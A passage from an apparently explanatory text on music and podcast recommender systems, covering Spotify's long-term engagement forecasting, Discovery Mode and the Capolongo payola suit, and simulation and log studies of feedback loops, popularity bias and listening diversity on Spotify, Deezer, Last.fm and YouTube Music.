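The service also has to decide which new podcasts to try. This is called a *bandit problem*, after slot machines, because a gambler has to divide their money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. McDonald and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. For each podcast, the system draws a random value from the plausible range in its forecast, then recommends the podcast with the highest draw. Podcasts with uncertain forecasts sometimes get high draws and are tried, while clearly poor ones soon stop being recommended.

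They compared this system with two alternatives by replaying recorded listening to 200 further podcasts over 180 simulated days. One alternative waited for the full 60-day results, so it spent two months recommending with almost no information. The other rated each podcast by whether people came back the next day. It did about as well as the new system for about a month but then settled on podcasts that weren't the best. The new system performed almost as well as an imaginary one that had every 60-day outcome immediately.

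*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same title, reports a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of Spotify users. The comparison group had the ranker from the earlier experiments, which gave every new podcast the same default stickiness. When the ranker used the early forecasts, recommendations of recent podcasts led to nearly 30% more discoveries each time a podcast was shown, and to over 50% more listening over the next 60 days. For podcasts of all ages, 60-day listening minutes per recommendation rose by more than 10%, although discoveries fell slightly. Spotify has since used the method for podcast recommendations worldwide. The live test left out the random draws, so it supports the forecasting but doesn't show whether the exploration works.

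None of this shows that the same target would suit songs. New episodes give people a reason to return to a podcast, but a song stays the same and people may tire of it. Maystre and colleagues suggest, however, that listeners form similar habits with albums, creators and playlists. Yandex also looked beyond the first play when it tested its Sona model on music in 2026, reporting active users and total listening time alongside likes.

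### Long-term engagement is still engagement

A 60-day target corrects some of the mistakes of a 30-second one. For example, a podcast with a misleading title may get many first plays, but few people will return to it. Return days are still a form of *engagement*, or measured use, so Ben's rain recordings would score 60 out of 60.

The unit of reward also matters. Under Spotify's reward of one point per day, someone who plays five minutes of a podcast on ten days counts for ten times as much as someone who listens for five hours in one sitting. A reward based on minutes would favour the second listener, with 300 minutes against 50. Neither unit measures the listener's considered preference, meaning whether they were glad to have spent the time that way.

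Growing use can also coincide with a weaker attachment to music. *The Music Industry's Personalization Paradox* (MIDiA Research, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 16- to 19-year-olds streamed music for more hours a week than any other age group. But only about a third of them talked about music with friends or family at least once a month, the lowest share of any group except people over 65. A service that measured success only by hours would have rated these teenagers highest. MIDiA, an entertainment research firm, thinks the industry may be misreading rising hours as a sign of health. The survey doesn't show that personalisation is why teenagers talk about music so little, and they may have other things to talk about.

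Long-term targets might still favour better recommendations in some respects. Anderson and colleagues found that people with varied listening were more likely to stay with Spotify, so a service that wants to keep its subscribers may have some reason to recommend varied music.

### Discovery Mode

A song's position can also depend on what its owner has agreed to pay. Under Discovery Mode, artists and labels select songs they want Spotify to favour. Spotify charges no upfront fee but keeps 30% of the recording royalties on certain streams of those songs. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*, the scheme applies to Radio, Autoplay and Mixes. Spotify takes no commission on plays that start from a search or from the listener's own library.

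Artists who want to set up their own campaigns need at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. To be eligible, a song must have been out for at least 30 days and have had at least 20 streams from Radio, Autoplay or Mixes in the past 28 days. The scheme can therefore promote only songs that Spotify already recommends at least a little. Spotify's *Discovery Mode Self-Serve Terms and Conditions* don't guarantee artists playlist placement, streams or new listeners.

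The terms don't give the size of the boost, but even a modest one could change the order of two songs with similar scores. If a save has a weight of 6 in Anna's example, the soul record scores 0.90 and the piano piece 0.82. A 15% boost would raise the piano piece to 0.94 and put it first. Anna's log would then show one more piano piece, without marking the play as promoted.

The 30% commission applies to every stream of the song in these parts of the app, including those it would have had anyway. A song with 1,000 such streams a month needs about 1,430 to earn the same after the deduction. If competing songs also join, the boosts may cancel out, leaving each song with roughly the streams it had before and 30% less money from them. The US House Judiciary Committee (2021) raised this possibility in a letter to Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, while Spotify was still testing the scheme.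 It warned of a "race to the bottom" if musicians and their labels came to think they had to take a pay cut to get noticed.

Listeners have a different complaint. In *Class Action Complaint*, Capolongo (2025) sued Spotify in New York on behalf of subscribers nationwide, calling Discovery Mode a modern form of *payola*, the undisclosed payments record companies once made to radio DJs. Congress made payola on radio a crime in 1960, but she relied on New York's laws against deceptive practices and false advertising. She argued that Spotify sells its recommendations as "made just for you" while hiding the commercial incentives behind them. She preferred music outside the mainstream, but Spotify kept recommending Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. That doesn't show that Discovery Mode was responsible, because a recommender trained on other people's plays can favour popular artists without any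 payment.

Spotify presents the scheme as a way to reach people in the parts of the app where they are most open to new music. Feiyr, a distributor that takes part, says Spotify adjusts its recommendations if listeners don't interact with a song. If so, payment improves a song's chances without guaranteeing it a place, and listeners' reactions still count. That doesn't answer Capolongo's objection that Spotify doesn't tell listeners when money has influenced a recommendation.

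The courts haven't answered it either. Spotify asked for arbitration under its terms of use, and Judge Koeltl granted the request on 30 April (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). He also dismissed the class claims, and the case is on hold until the arbitration ends, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. Spotify did not win a ruling that Discovery Mode is lawful, as The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* points out.

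Without a class action, few listeners have much reason to bring a claim. Capolongo put her own damages at $5 to $21, less than the $215 filing fee for arbitration, though Koeltl noted that the arbitrator can make the losing side pay. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026) invited Spotify users to sign up for individual claims of "$500 or more", but the firm has since closed the list to new clients.

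A state investigation could force more disclosure. In April 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, according to Audacy's *Texas AG Paxton launches investigation into streaming services for alleged payola*. He wants to know whether any of them has undisclosed financial arrangements that improve a song's visibility, playlist placement or recommendation ranking.

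## What happens when a system learns from choices it influenced

The service trains its next model partly on the plays that result from its recommendations, whether or not a payment influenced them. Training on those plays can distort the service's estimate of a listener's taste even if her taste never changes.

### A loop with a fixed taste

Take a third listener, Clara. When she picks the music herself, 60% of her plays are folk and 40% are jazz, and this never changes. She picks half of her plays and takes the other half from the recommender, so her *adoption rate*, the share of her choices that come from recommendations, is 50%. The service retrains once a month. If folk made up a share p of last month's plays, the service recommends folk with probability

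p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

and jazz the rest of the time. Squaring exaggerates whichever genre is ahead. At 60% folk, the formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Real systems can exaggerate more than this, since a ranker that always played the higher-scoring genre would offer Clara nothing but folk.

| | Folk share the service learns from | Chance that it recommends folk | Folk share of Clara's next plays |
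| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First retraining | 60% | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Second | 64.6% | 76.9% | 68.5% |
| Third | 68.5% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| Eventually | 75% | 90% | 75% |

The share stops at 75% because the service then recommends folk 90% of the time, and 75% is halfway between that and Clara's own 60%. Anyone reading her history would conclude that she likes folk three times as much as jazz.

Recommending alone accounts for only part of the rise. If the service trained only on the plays Clara chose herself, its data would be 60% folk every month, it would recommend folk 69.2% of the time, and folk would make up 64.6% of her total plays. The other ten percentage points come from retraining on plays that the service caused. The rise also depends on the service exaggerating her preference for folk. If it recommended folk exactly as often as folk appeared in her history, her total would stay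 at 60% however often it retrained.

At full adoption, Clara's own choices no longer limit the share of folk, which rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and on towards 100%. The result also depends on where she starts, whereas at 50% adoption she ends up at 75% folk from any starting point. If her first month were 45% folk, the same formula would take her to 100% jazz at full adoption, although she prefers folk.

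The service's operators could easily mistake this for progress. A model that always predicted "folk" would be correct for 60% of Clara's plays at first and 75% later, without having learned anything about her.

### Early theory

Statisticians call this problem *confounding*. Clara's plays have two causes, her taste and the recommender, and a model that ignores the recommender attributes everything to taste. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the consequences by simulating communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. In every round, new items arrived and each user consumed one item, chosen by weighing what they knew of their own preferences against each item's position in a ranked list.

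To see whether people's behaviour converged, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user most similar to them and calculated the *Jaccard index*, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. If two people have each played ten artists and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is good, because people with similar tastes should often like the same things, so they compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

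Overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back when the recommenders trained only once. When they retrained every round, it kept growing past the ideal, and users got no corresponding benefit from what they consumed. This happened with every method except random recommendation, including matrix factorisation and a simple popularity ranking. The users who did worst compared with the ideal tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

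Chaney and colleagues also pointed out that testing recommenders on old logs favors new systems that resemble the one that produced the logs, because people could mostly play only what that system offered. The tests of Spotify's NEO model on recorded data are open to this bias. One remedy, which looked promising in Chaney and colleagues' first trials, is to weight logged plays differently to offset the old system's influence. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) argues more generally that a recommender can escape the loop if it estimates the effect of each recommendation.

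In these models, the recommender estimates people's tastes incorrectly but does not change them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let interest change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their simulations, a user's interest in an item is a number that can rise when the user clicks on the item and fall when the user ignores it, and greater interest makes a click more likely. They call interest *degenerate* if it ends up arbitrarily far from where it started.

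They proved that this happens to an item the service keeps showing if three conditions hold: interest changes by a limited amount each time, it rises on average by at least some fixed amount once it is high enough, and it falls on average by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough. Reinforcement by clicks can easily meet these conditions. If someone clicks 70% of the time, and each click adds one step of interest while each refusal removes one, interest rises by an average of 0.4 steps per showing, which makes the next click more likely.

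In this model the recommender controls only how fast a user's interest moves to extremes. A perfectly accurate recommender that always shows the user's current favourites gets there faster than one that is still learning, and random recommendation is slowest. Exploration doesn't reliably help, because trying more items can reveal the ones that most reinforce interest in themselves. The dependable protection is to limit how often the service shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Music services have that supply, but many of their users want to hear the same song again. The theorem also doesn't establish whether real interest behaves like this, and a song that people tire of would break its conditions.

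### The diversity paradox

Later researchers described a puzzle they call the *diversity paradox*. Recommendations seem to make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everyone's consumption on fewer items, as in the earlier example of four listeners who all end up with artists A and B. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with most of the recommenders they tried on Amazon purchases. Four months later, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), they added music, followed each simulation month by month, and concluded instead that the gain in individual diversity was illusory.

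The music data come from Last.fm users between 2006 and 2008. Removing people who weren't active in at least three months of each year left 366 users and 9,254 artists. The researchers set up the recommenders with six months of real listening, then simulated 24 months. Each simulated listener played as many items per day as the real person had.

For each play in the simulation, the listener follows the recommender with a probability equal to the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses freely. A listener who follows the recommender gets one of its top 20 recommendations, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the accumulated plays. After the first year, it uses only the original data and the latest twelve months, to save computing. Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders, including matrix factorisation, several neural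 networks and ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items that share listeners with those the person already plays. They ran each recommender five times at each adoption rate (0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%).

They measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a listener plays all of their artists equally often and approaches 1 if one artist among many gets nearly every play, so a higher value means less diversity. They averaged listeners' coefficients to measure individual diversity and calculated one coefficient from everyone's combined plays to measure collective diversity. They measured how alike listeners were with the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs.

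At the end of the 24 months, higher adoption had these effects:

| | Last.fm | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual Gini | Much lower with all eight recommenders | Slightly changed |
| Collective Gini | Slightly changed, often highest at middling adoption | Generally higher, rising from 0.71 to 0.95 with one recommender |
| Similarity between people | Up by about 15% at most | More than doubled with three recommenders |

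The paradox therefore appears mainly in the shopping data. On Last.fm, the individual gain came with little extra concentration, and ItemKNN improved both kinds of diversity at full adoption. With a recommender called SpectralCF, however, each artist had almost the same number of listeners as in the original data, and people mostly divided their plays more evenly among artists they already knew.

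In the month-by-month results, however, individual Gini rose throughout the simulation at every adoption rate in both datasets, so individual diversity fell. On Last.fm, it fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Listeners with high adoption rates started with a lower Gini but followed a similar path. Barlacchi and colleagues infer that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume, however much they rely on recommendations.

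### When nobody follows the recommendations

Individual diversity also fell in the run with an adoption rate of zero. The recommender still retrained every month in that run, but nobody played anything because of it, so it couldn't have narrowed anyone's listening. Something else in the simulation must cause at least part of the decline, and the most likely cause is the model of free choice.

When a simulated listener chooses freely, the options are 40% items that are popular with everyone that month, 40% items the listener has played most and 20% random items the listener has never played. Each option gets a utility:

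V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

c is the listener's average number of interactions, G is the listener's Gini coefficient, s is the item's total plays across all listeners, and λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items. The chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ is larger for more exploratory listeners.

Since c is the same for every option, it has no effect on which one the listener picks. Apart from the rarity bonus and the noise, only popularity distinguishes the options. The formula has no term for whether Clara prefers folk. Her past affects her choice through the items she has played most, which supply 40% of the options, and through G, which sets how strongly popularity attracts her.

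This gives free choice its own feedback loop. If τ is 1 and we ignore the bonus and the noise, a listener with a Gini of 0.5 is about 10 times as likely to pick an artist with 10,000 plays as one with 100. A listener with a Gini of 0.7 is about 25 times as likely. Uneven listening strengthens the pull of popularity, which can make listening more uneven still. The pool of past favourites has a similar effect, because artists enter it by being played. The simulation updates all of these quantities as plays accumulate, so individual diversity very likely falls at zero adoption.

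Barlacchi and colleagues present the choice model as a structured baseline, more realistic than pure popularity and less arbitrary than chance. That is reasonable, but it means the decline over time can't be attributed to recommendation. Isolating the effect of recommendation requires comparing simulations with different adoption rates in the same month. Suppose, for illustration, that average Gini rises from 0.50 to 0.60 without recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. Listening becomes less even in both cases, but it is still more even with recommendations than without them. The Last.fm results follow this pattern. Barlacchi and colleagues call the end-point comparison illusory, but it is the one that measures the effect of recommendation, at least within their model.

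The Gini coefficient can also rise when a listener explores, because it counts only artists the listener has already played. Someone who has played ten artists ten times each has a Gini of 0. If she then tries ten new artists once each, her Gini rises to 0.41, and by this measure her diversity has fallen. Some of the reported decline may therefore come from simulated listeners trying new artists, which the free-choice model has them do regularly.

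Real recommenders may still narrow listening, since the people they influence might choose very differently from the formula when left alone. But if listening can narrow without a recommender, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. A fall in the diversity of someone's listening over two years on Spotify could have happened without Spotify's recommendations.

### Popular artists

Simulated listeners behave as the researcher assumes they will, but *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on millions of daily visitors to the YouTube Music homepage. Google continuously trains the homepage's ranking model on the past four weeks of what people saw and did. New releases and unfamiliar music start at a disadvantage because they compete with songs the listener is already known to play.

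The engineers first tried raising the scores of recent releases. People saw many more of them at first, but within days the number had dropped back to normal. Visitors hadn't clicked on enough of the extra songs, so the retrained model lowered their scores, and another part of the system demoted items it had shown too often. Over two weeks, engagement with new releases didn't measurably increase. The loop limited the change here because it was learning from people who were free to ignore what they saw. Clara's case had no such limit, because half of her plays followed the recommender whatever it offered.

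Another experiment corrected for *position bias*, the tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page. The top spots often go to songs the person already plays, and a model that ignores position counts some clicks caused by placement as signs of preference. Ranganathan and colleagues added a small component that learned the effect of position during training, and removed it when ranking. The least-shown 20% of items then appeared 9.2% more often, the most-shown 1% appeared less often, and engagement with music new to the listener rose by 4.7%. Some of the popular items' lead had evidently come from their position on the page.

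Engagement with songs less than a week old, however, fell by 3.4%, because new songs by famous artists had benefited from the same bias. Ranganathan and colleagues also tried weighting the logged data to correct for the old system's influence, much as Chaney and colleagues had proposed, but the variants they tried made training unstable and never reached listeners. Two weeks is also too short to show how an intervention affects the range of music people play over years.

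Popularity bias affects listeners as well as artists. *Support the underground* (Kowald, Muellner and colleagues, 2021) compared about 2,000 Last.fm users who mostly played less popular music with a similar number of mainstream listeners, and found that standard methods made less accurate predictions for the first group. Within that group, fans of ambient music got better recommendations than fans of hard rock. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021), most of the recommenders tested increased popularity bias for female listeners. Both studies measured a single round of recommendation. If listeners accept poorly fitting suggestions anyway, the next model will learn from those choices, and the simulations by Chaney and colleagues suggest that these listeners lose the most from retraining.

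### Women artists

A recommender can reproduce the proportions in its data and still rank one group lower in the list. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) tested the matrix factorisation method of Hu and colleagues on the listening histories of 112,291 Last.fm users, counting only solo artists listed as female or male. Women made up 25.3% of the artists people had listened to and 25.4% of those recommended, so the recommendations appeared proportionate.

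The order was less equal. Counting the top place as 0, the first man appeared at position 0.6 on average and the first woman at 6.8. Some gap is unavoidable when three quarters of the artists are men, but in a random list the first woman appeared at 3.3, so the recommender roughly doubled how far down the list a listener had to go to reach her. People mostly play what is near the top, so artists placed lower get fewer plays for the next model to learn from.

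Ferraro and colleagues had also interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. Most opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed platforms should promote women's music, and some wanted the change to be gradual so listeners wouldn't resent it. The researchers therefore simulated a rule that moves every male artist down a fixed number of places. In each of 20 rounds, every listener played all ten recommended artists, and the model retrained.

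Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations by almost two percentage points and reduced a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 4.9% on average. Moving them down 20 places raised the share by more than six points and reduced accuracy by 15%. The rule became less necessary over successive rounds because the retrained model began to recommend more women without it.

Retraining wiped out the boost to new releases on YouTube Music but reinforced the boost to women artists in Ferraro and colleagues' study. This may be because the study assumed that listeners play everything they are offered, so retraining would have reinforced any intervention. Real listeners might also play the promoted women's music, but if they skipped it, the boost might disappear as it did on YouTube Music.

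### Local music

The House of Commons committee heard in 2021 that services trained on global play counts could favour the music of large countries. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, simulated this with about 12,000 Last.fm users and 100,000 tracks. At the start, about 18% of the average listener's music came from their own country. In each of 100 rounds, every listener accepted one new track from a list of ten, and the recommender was then retrained.

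The table shows how much the average shares of local and US music had changed after 100 rounds, compared with people's original histories. A fall of 39.7% takes local music from 18% to about 11%.

| Recommender | Local music in recommendations | US music in recommendations | Local music in histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | −22.5% |
| NeuMF (neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% | −19.5% |
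| MultiVAE (neural network) | −21.2% | +7.5% | −10.5% |
| BPR (matrix factorisation) | −6.6% | +3.5% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN (graph network) | −3.5% | +0.5% | −3.6% |
| ItemKNN (overlapping audiences) | +0.4% | +4.8% | +2.1% |

The effect depended heavily on the recommender. NeuMF reduced the share of local music nearly as much as a plain popularity chart did, while the changes under LightGCN were too small to distinguish from chance. ItemKNN preserved the average share of local music but changed the mix of countries in individual listeners' music more than any other personalised method, so some people must have received much more local music than before and others much less.

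For many countries, local music's share fell without a significant rise in the US share. Lesota and colleagues think a small starting share may be enough to put a country's music at a disadvantage. Under the NeuMF recommendation model, local music lost about two thirds of its share among Japanese listeners and a third among Finnish ones.

These numbers probably overstate what would happen on a real service. Simulated listeners always accepted a recommendation and could never replay a song, so a Finnish listener who would have played one Finnish band all year had to keep moving on to other songs. The simulation also had no group without recommendations, a problem similar to the one in the Barlacchi study.

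Australia offers some evidence from outside simulations. In Lesota and colleagues' study, the share of local music in the histories of 193 Australian listeners fell by 26% to 34% under all five personalised recommenders, though ItemKNN's fall wasn't statistically significant. Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, examined the 10,000 artists most streamed in Australia for a report published by the Australia Institute in November 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of Australian artists among them fell by 20% and their streams by 30%, according to the Association of Artist Managers' *Reversing The Decline of Australian Music* (2025). Page blamed the decline on algorithms that take account of language but not geography.

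The Victorian Music Development Office commissioned the playlist analysis mentioned earlier. Two of the researchers, Mohsin Malik and Guy Morrow, describe it in the University of Melbourne article, where they give the fall in the number of Australian artists as 30%. They found no evidence that algorithms were "killing" Australian music, but algorithmic playlists in all seven countries closely resembled the American ones and contained only a quarter as many different tracks as editorial playlists. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample and 22% of the Australian ones, so a system that favours familiar names will tend to favour Americans even if it ignores nationality. The difference in audience size also favours American artists. Limelight's *New research examines Australian music in Spotify algorithms* reports 115 million active Spotify users in North America and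 12.5 million in Australia.

Spotify's *Striking Gold* reports that 81% of listeners feel Australian music is visible and easy to explore on streaming platforms. This doesn't contradict Page's numbers, because listeners can feel that way while playing less Australian music.

Malik and Morrow believe a feedback loop is making the imbalance worse. That is plausible, but their data are a single snapshot. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same playlists through several months of retraining and record what Australians played from them and what they chose for themselves.

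## What listening records show about narrowing

Spotify records both what its recommenders play and what people choose for themselves, so it can compare the two without simulating listeners. Anderson and colleagues made this comparison using the listening histories of more than 100 million users, covering about 70 billion plays in the first 28 days of July 2019. They mostly report results for paying subscribers, because free accounts restrict skipping and choosing songs.

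The researchers counted a play as chosen if the listener reached the song through a search, their own collection or a playlist made by another user. Plays from personalised playlists, radio and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors counted as recommended. Editors therefore picked some of the recommended songs, even though the paper's title refers to "algorithmic effects".

### The generalist-specialist score

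To measure individual diversity, Anderson and colleagues used the *generalist-specialist score*, or GS-score. It is the average cosine similarity between a listener's taste vector and the songs that went into it:

GS = (1/W) Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ), where μ = (1/W) Σ wⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the vector of song j, wⱼ is the number of times the person played it, W is their total number of plays and μ is the taste vector. The score is higher when the songs lie closer together, so a higher score means less diverse listening. People with high scores are *specialists*, and those with low scores are *generalists*.

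Ben played folk 60 times and rain recordings 40 times. He has a similarity of 0.83 to folk and 0.55 to rain, so his score is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.55, or about 0.72. If he had played only folk, it would be 1. Among active Spotify users, scores centred on about 0.5. Scores that low are possible because real song vectors have 40 numbers and can point in many more directions than Ben's.

The GS-score improves on a simple count by using the similarity between songs. Someone who splits their listening evenly between a funk song and a Gregorian chant has a lower GS-score than someone who splits it evenly between two Beatles songs.

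### Chosen and recommended plays on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues scored how similar each subscriber's plays were to one another, with separate scores for chosen and recommended listening. For the vast majority of subscribers, the recommended plays were more alike. The researchers had expected some difference, since recommenders look for songs similar to those a person already plays, but they found the size of the difference striking.

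Some of the gap may come from the arithmetic of the score. A person with only one recommended play has a score of exactly 1 for recommended listening, whatever the song. If all the song vectors have length 1 and any two songs have a similarity of 0.25, the score for n different songs is

√((1 + 0.25(n − 1)) / n)

That gives 0.63 for five songs, 0.57 for ten and 0.51 for a hundred, although the songs are equally varied in each case. People who seldom use recommendations will therefore look more specialised in their recommended listening. Anderson and colleagues describe no adjustment for this when they compare the two scores. The effect is probably small for heavy users, since the average person in the data had about 700 plays in the month.

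The difference also varied with age. Subscribers aged 18 to 24 tended to listen to more varied music than people over 45 when they chose it themselves, and less varied music when it was recommended. Men and women hardly differed.

The diversity of each person's listening was fairly stable. Anderson and colleagues ranked each subscriber's diversity against that of others who played a similar number of songs. The correlation between these rankings was 0.72 for July and August 2018, and 0.56 for July 2018 and July 2019. People whose listening became more varied over the year played relatively more from their own libraries and playlists and relatively less from every kind of recommended source. People whose listening narrowed showed the opposite shift.

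### Why the difference isn't evidence of cause

These results could mean that recommendation narrowed listening, or only that people used recommendations when they wanted similar songs. Anderson and colleagues raise both possibilities and say their data can't separate them.

Suppose Anna likes to cook to soul, and over a month a Spotify radio station plays her 50 soul songs while she cooks. At other times she chooses her own music, with 25 plays of soul and 25 of metal. If the vectors for soul and metal are at right angles, her recommended listening scores 1, her chosen listening 0.71 and the two together 0.79. Her listening history can't show whether the radio narrowed her listening, because that depends on what she would have played without it. If she would have cooked to soul albums, her overall score would still be 0.79, so the radio didn't narrow anything. It did if she would have cooked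 to whatever album came to mind, including some metal.

The changes over time have the same problem. A new interest in metal could raise both Anna's individual diversity and her share of chosen listening by leading her to search for bands and build playlists. Events outside the app can matter too. *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, which uses several years of data from the French streaming service Deezer, links wider listening to travel and lockdowns.

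To find out whether recommendations caused the narrowing, Spotify would have to randomly vary its recommendations and measure the diversity of what people then played, as it has done with podcasts.

### Subscribers who listen widely

Spotify has a commercial reason to care about the answer because generalists were better customers. Anderson and colleagues looked at tens of millions of people who used the service in July 2018 and followed up a year later. The table compares people who played similar amounts of music, and gives rates in percentage points above or below the average for all users.

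| | Specialists | Generalists | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least active subscribers: left the service | 30 above | 5 above | 25 |
| Highly active subscribers: left the service | 3 above | 7 below | 10 |
| Most active free users: became subscribers | 3 above | 38 above | 35 |

Generalists were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave and up to 35 percentage points more likely to start paying. Few of the people who used the free version less subscribed, and the gap in subscribing was smaller among them.

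People who love music may both listen widely and consider a subscription worth the money, so making Ben listen to opera wouldn't necessarily keep him on Spotify. The link between wide listening and staying subscribed can still help a company predict who will leave without knowing why.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised test, with 540,000 users of the free version over one week. It used seven playlists, "All Out 50s" to "All Out 10s", each covering a decade. When someone opened one, the system ranked a pool of more than 400 songs, kept the top 70 to 100, and played them in random order. One group of users got the most popular songs. A second got the songs with the highest cosine similarity to their taste vector, which the researchers call ranking by relevance. A third got the songs ranked highest by a neural network trained on completed songs.

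| | Songs played | Songs skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance compared with popularity, specialists | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| Relevance compared with popularity, generalists | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| Neural network compared with relevance, specialists | +1.3% | −9.8% |
| Neural network compared with relevance, generalists | +1.8% | +0.9% |

Relevance increased listening in both groups, but more than twice as much for specialists. This makes sense because a taste vector describes a specialist well but may place a generalist somewhere between several kinds of music. The neural network added few plays in either group but greatly reduced skipping among specialists.

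Because Spotify assigned the rankings at random, we can tell that the ranking caused the extra plays. But the test measured plays and skips for a week, not whether anyone's listening became narrower. A service that used these results to choose a ranker would probably pick relevance or the neural network for everybody, even if popular songs from outside a listener's usual range would have broadened their listening over a year.

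### Four kinds of listener on Deezer

Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, got different results with data from Deezer. They analyzed 51 million plays by 8,639 randomly selected French subscribers during 2019, excluding plays shorter than 30 seconds. Unlike Anderson and colleagues, they separated algorithmic recommendations from playlists compiled by Deezer's editors. They sorted listeners into four types by how they accessed their music.

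The first four columns of figures below show the size of each group and where a typical member's plays came from. The last column shows *dispersion*, Villermet and colleagues' term for the number of different songs divided by the number of plays, averaged over the hours of the day. It is 1 if someone never repeats a song and close to 0 if they play the same few constantly.

| Type of listener | Share of sample | Chosen | Algorithmic | Editorial | Dispersion |
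| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very organic | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Organic | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% | 0.39 |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% | 0.41 |

The Deezer subscribers who relied least on recommendations replayed familiar songs the most, using the service like a record collection. Most subscribers belonged to this group, so an average over all users is a poor guide to the habits of people who let the service choose.

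Dispersion falls as people listen more, because they run out of songs they want to play and start repeating them. This could badly distort comparisons between light and heavy listeners. In a French panel described in Orange's *Music recommendation algorithms*, the most active tenth played more than 10,000 songs over the study and the least active tenth fewer than 450. But Villermet and colleagues found that very organic listeners still had the lowest dispersion when compared with others who played similar amounts.

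Within each group, people repeated songs most in the kind of listening they used most. For example, very organic listeners explored through recommendations, while algorithmic listeners spread their plays more widely when they turned to editors' playlists. This is again partly arithmetic, because a person's main source of music supplies more plays and so more chances to repeat a song.

Algorithms and editors also favoured different artists. Villermet and colleagues divided artists by popularity into four groups, each with a quarter of all plays. The top group contained 73 artists and the bottom one more than 160,000. The top 73 received roughly 15% of algorithmic plays and 30% of editorial ones. Even very organic listeners, who otherwise leaned towards famous artists, heard less famous ones through algorithmic recommendations. This is a useful check on simulations in which recommenders concentrate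 listening on a few popular artists. It also shows that combining editorial and algorithmic plays in one category can make opposite effects cancel out or hide each other.

Villermet and colleagues prefer the term "filter niches" to "filter bubbles" because the association between recommendation and diversity depends on the kind of listener. They think that people who want obscure music turn to the algorithm, and that the algorithm also leads people to obscure music. Their categories record only how each play started. If Anna finds a song through an algorithmic mix and then plays it 50 times from her library, those 50 plays count as her own choices, and the recommendation has made her chosen listening look more repetitive.

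### One month, three answers

The Spotify and Deezer results can both be right, because a GS-score measures how far apart songs are and dispersion measures how often they repeat. For example, suppose that in a new month Anna chooses five soul songs and five metal songs and plays each of them ten times. The service recommends 100 different songs, 25 each from soul, funk, R&B and disco. To calculate the GS-scores, assume that soul and metal are at right angles and that the four recommended genres lie in a row, each ten degrees from the next.

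| Measure | Chosen listening | Recommended listening | More diverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersion (different songs per play) | 0.10 | 1.00 | Recommended |
| Genre entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits | Recommended |
| GS-score (lower is more diverse) | 0.71 | 0.98 | Chosen |

*Genre entropy* measures how evenly plays are spread over genres. It is 1 bit when plays are split equally between two genres, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight. It counts funk and soul as just as different as metal and soul, so it ranks the recommendations as more varied. The GS-score ranks them as much less varied because all four genres lie close together.

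A person who wants the service to introduce new songs might care most about dispersion. The GS-score is more useful to someone who fears losing touch with metal. Genre entropy depends heavily on how the genres are defined. Recommendations drawn only from soul, funk, R&B and disco would score zero if the service merged those genres into one category.

Anderson and colleagues expected similar results with entropy or a Gini coefficient, because people's GS-scores were related to both. The strength of the correlation was 0.77 for genre entropy and 0.60 for a Gini coefficient across genres. Squaring these figures shows that GS-scores share about 59% of their variation with entropy and 36% with the Gini coefficient. The measures could still give quite different results, particularly for the difference between two parts of one person's listening, which these correlations don't test.

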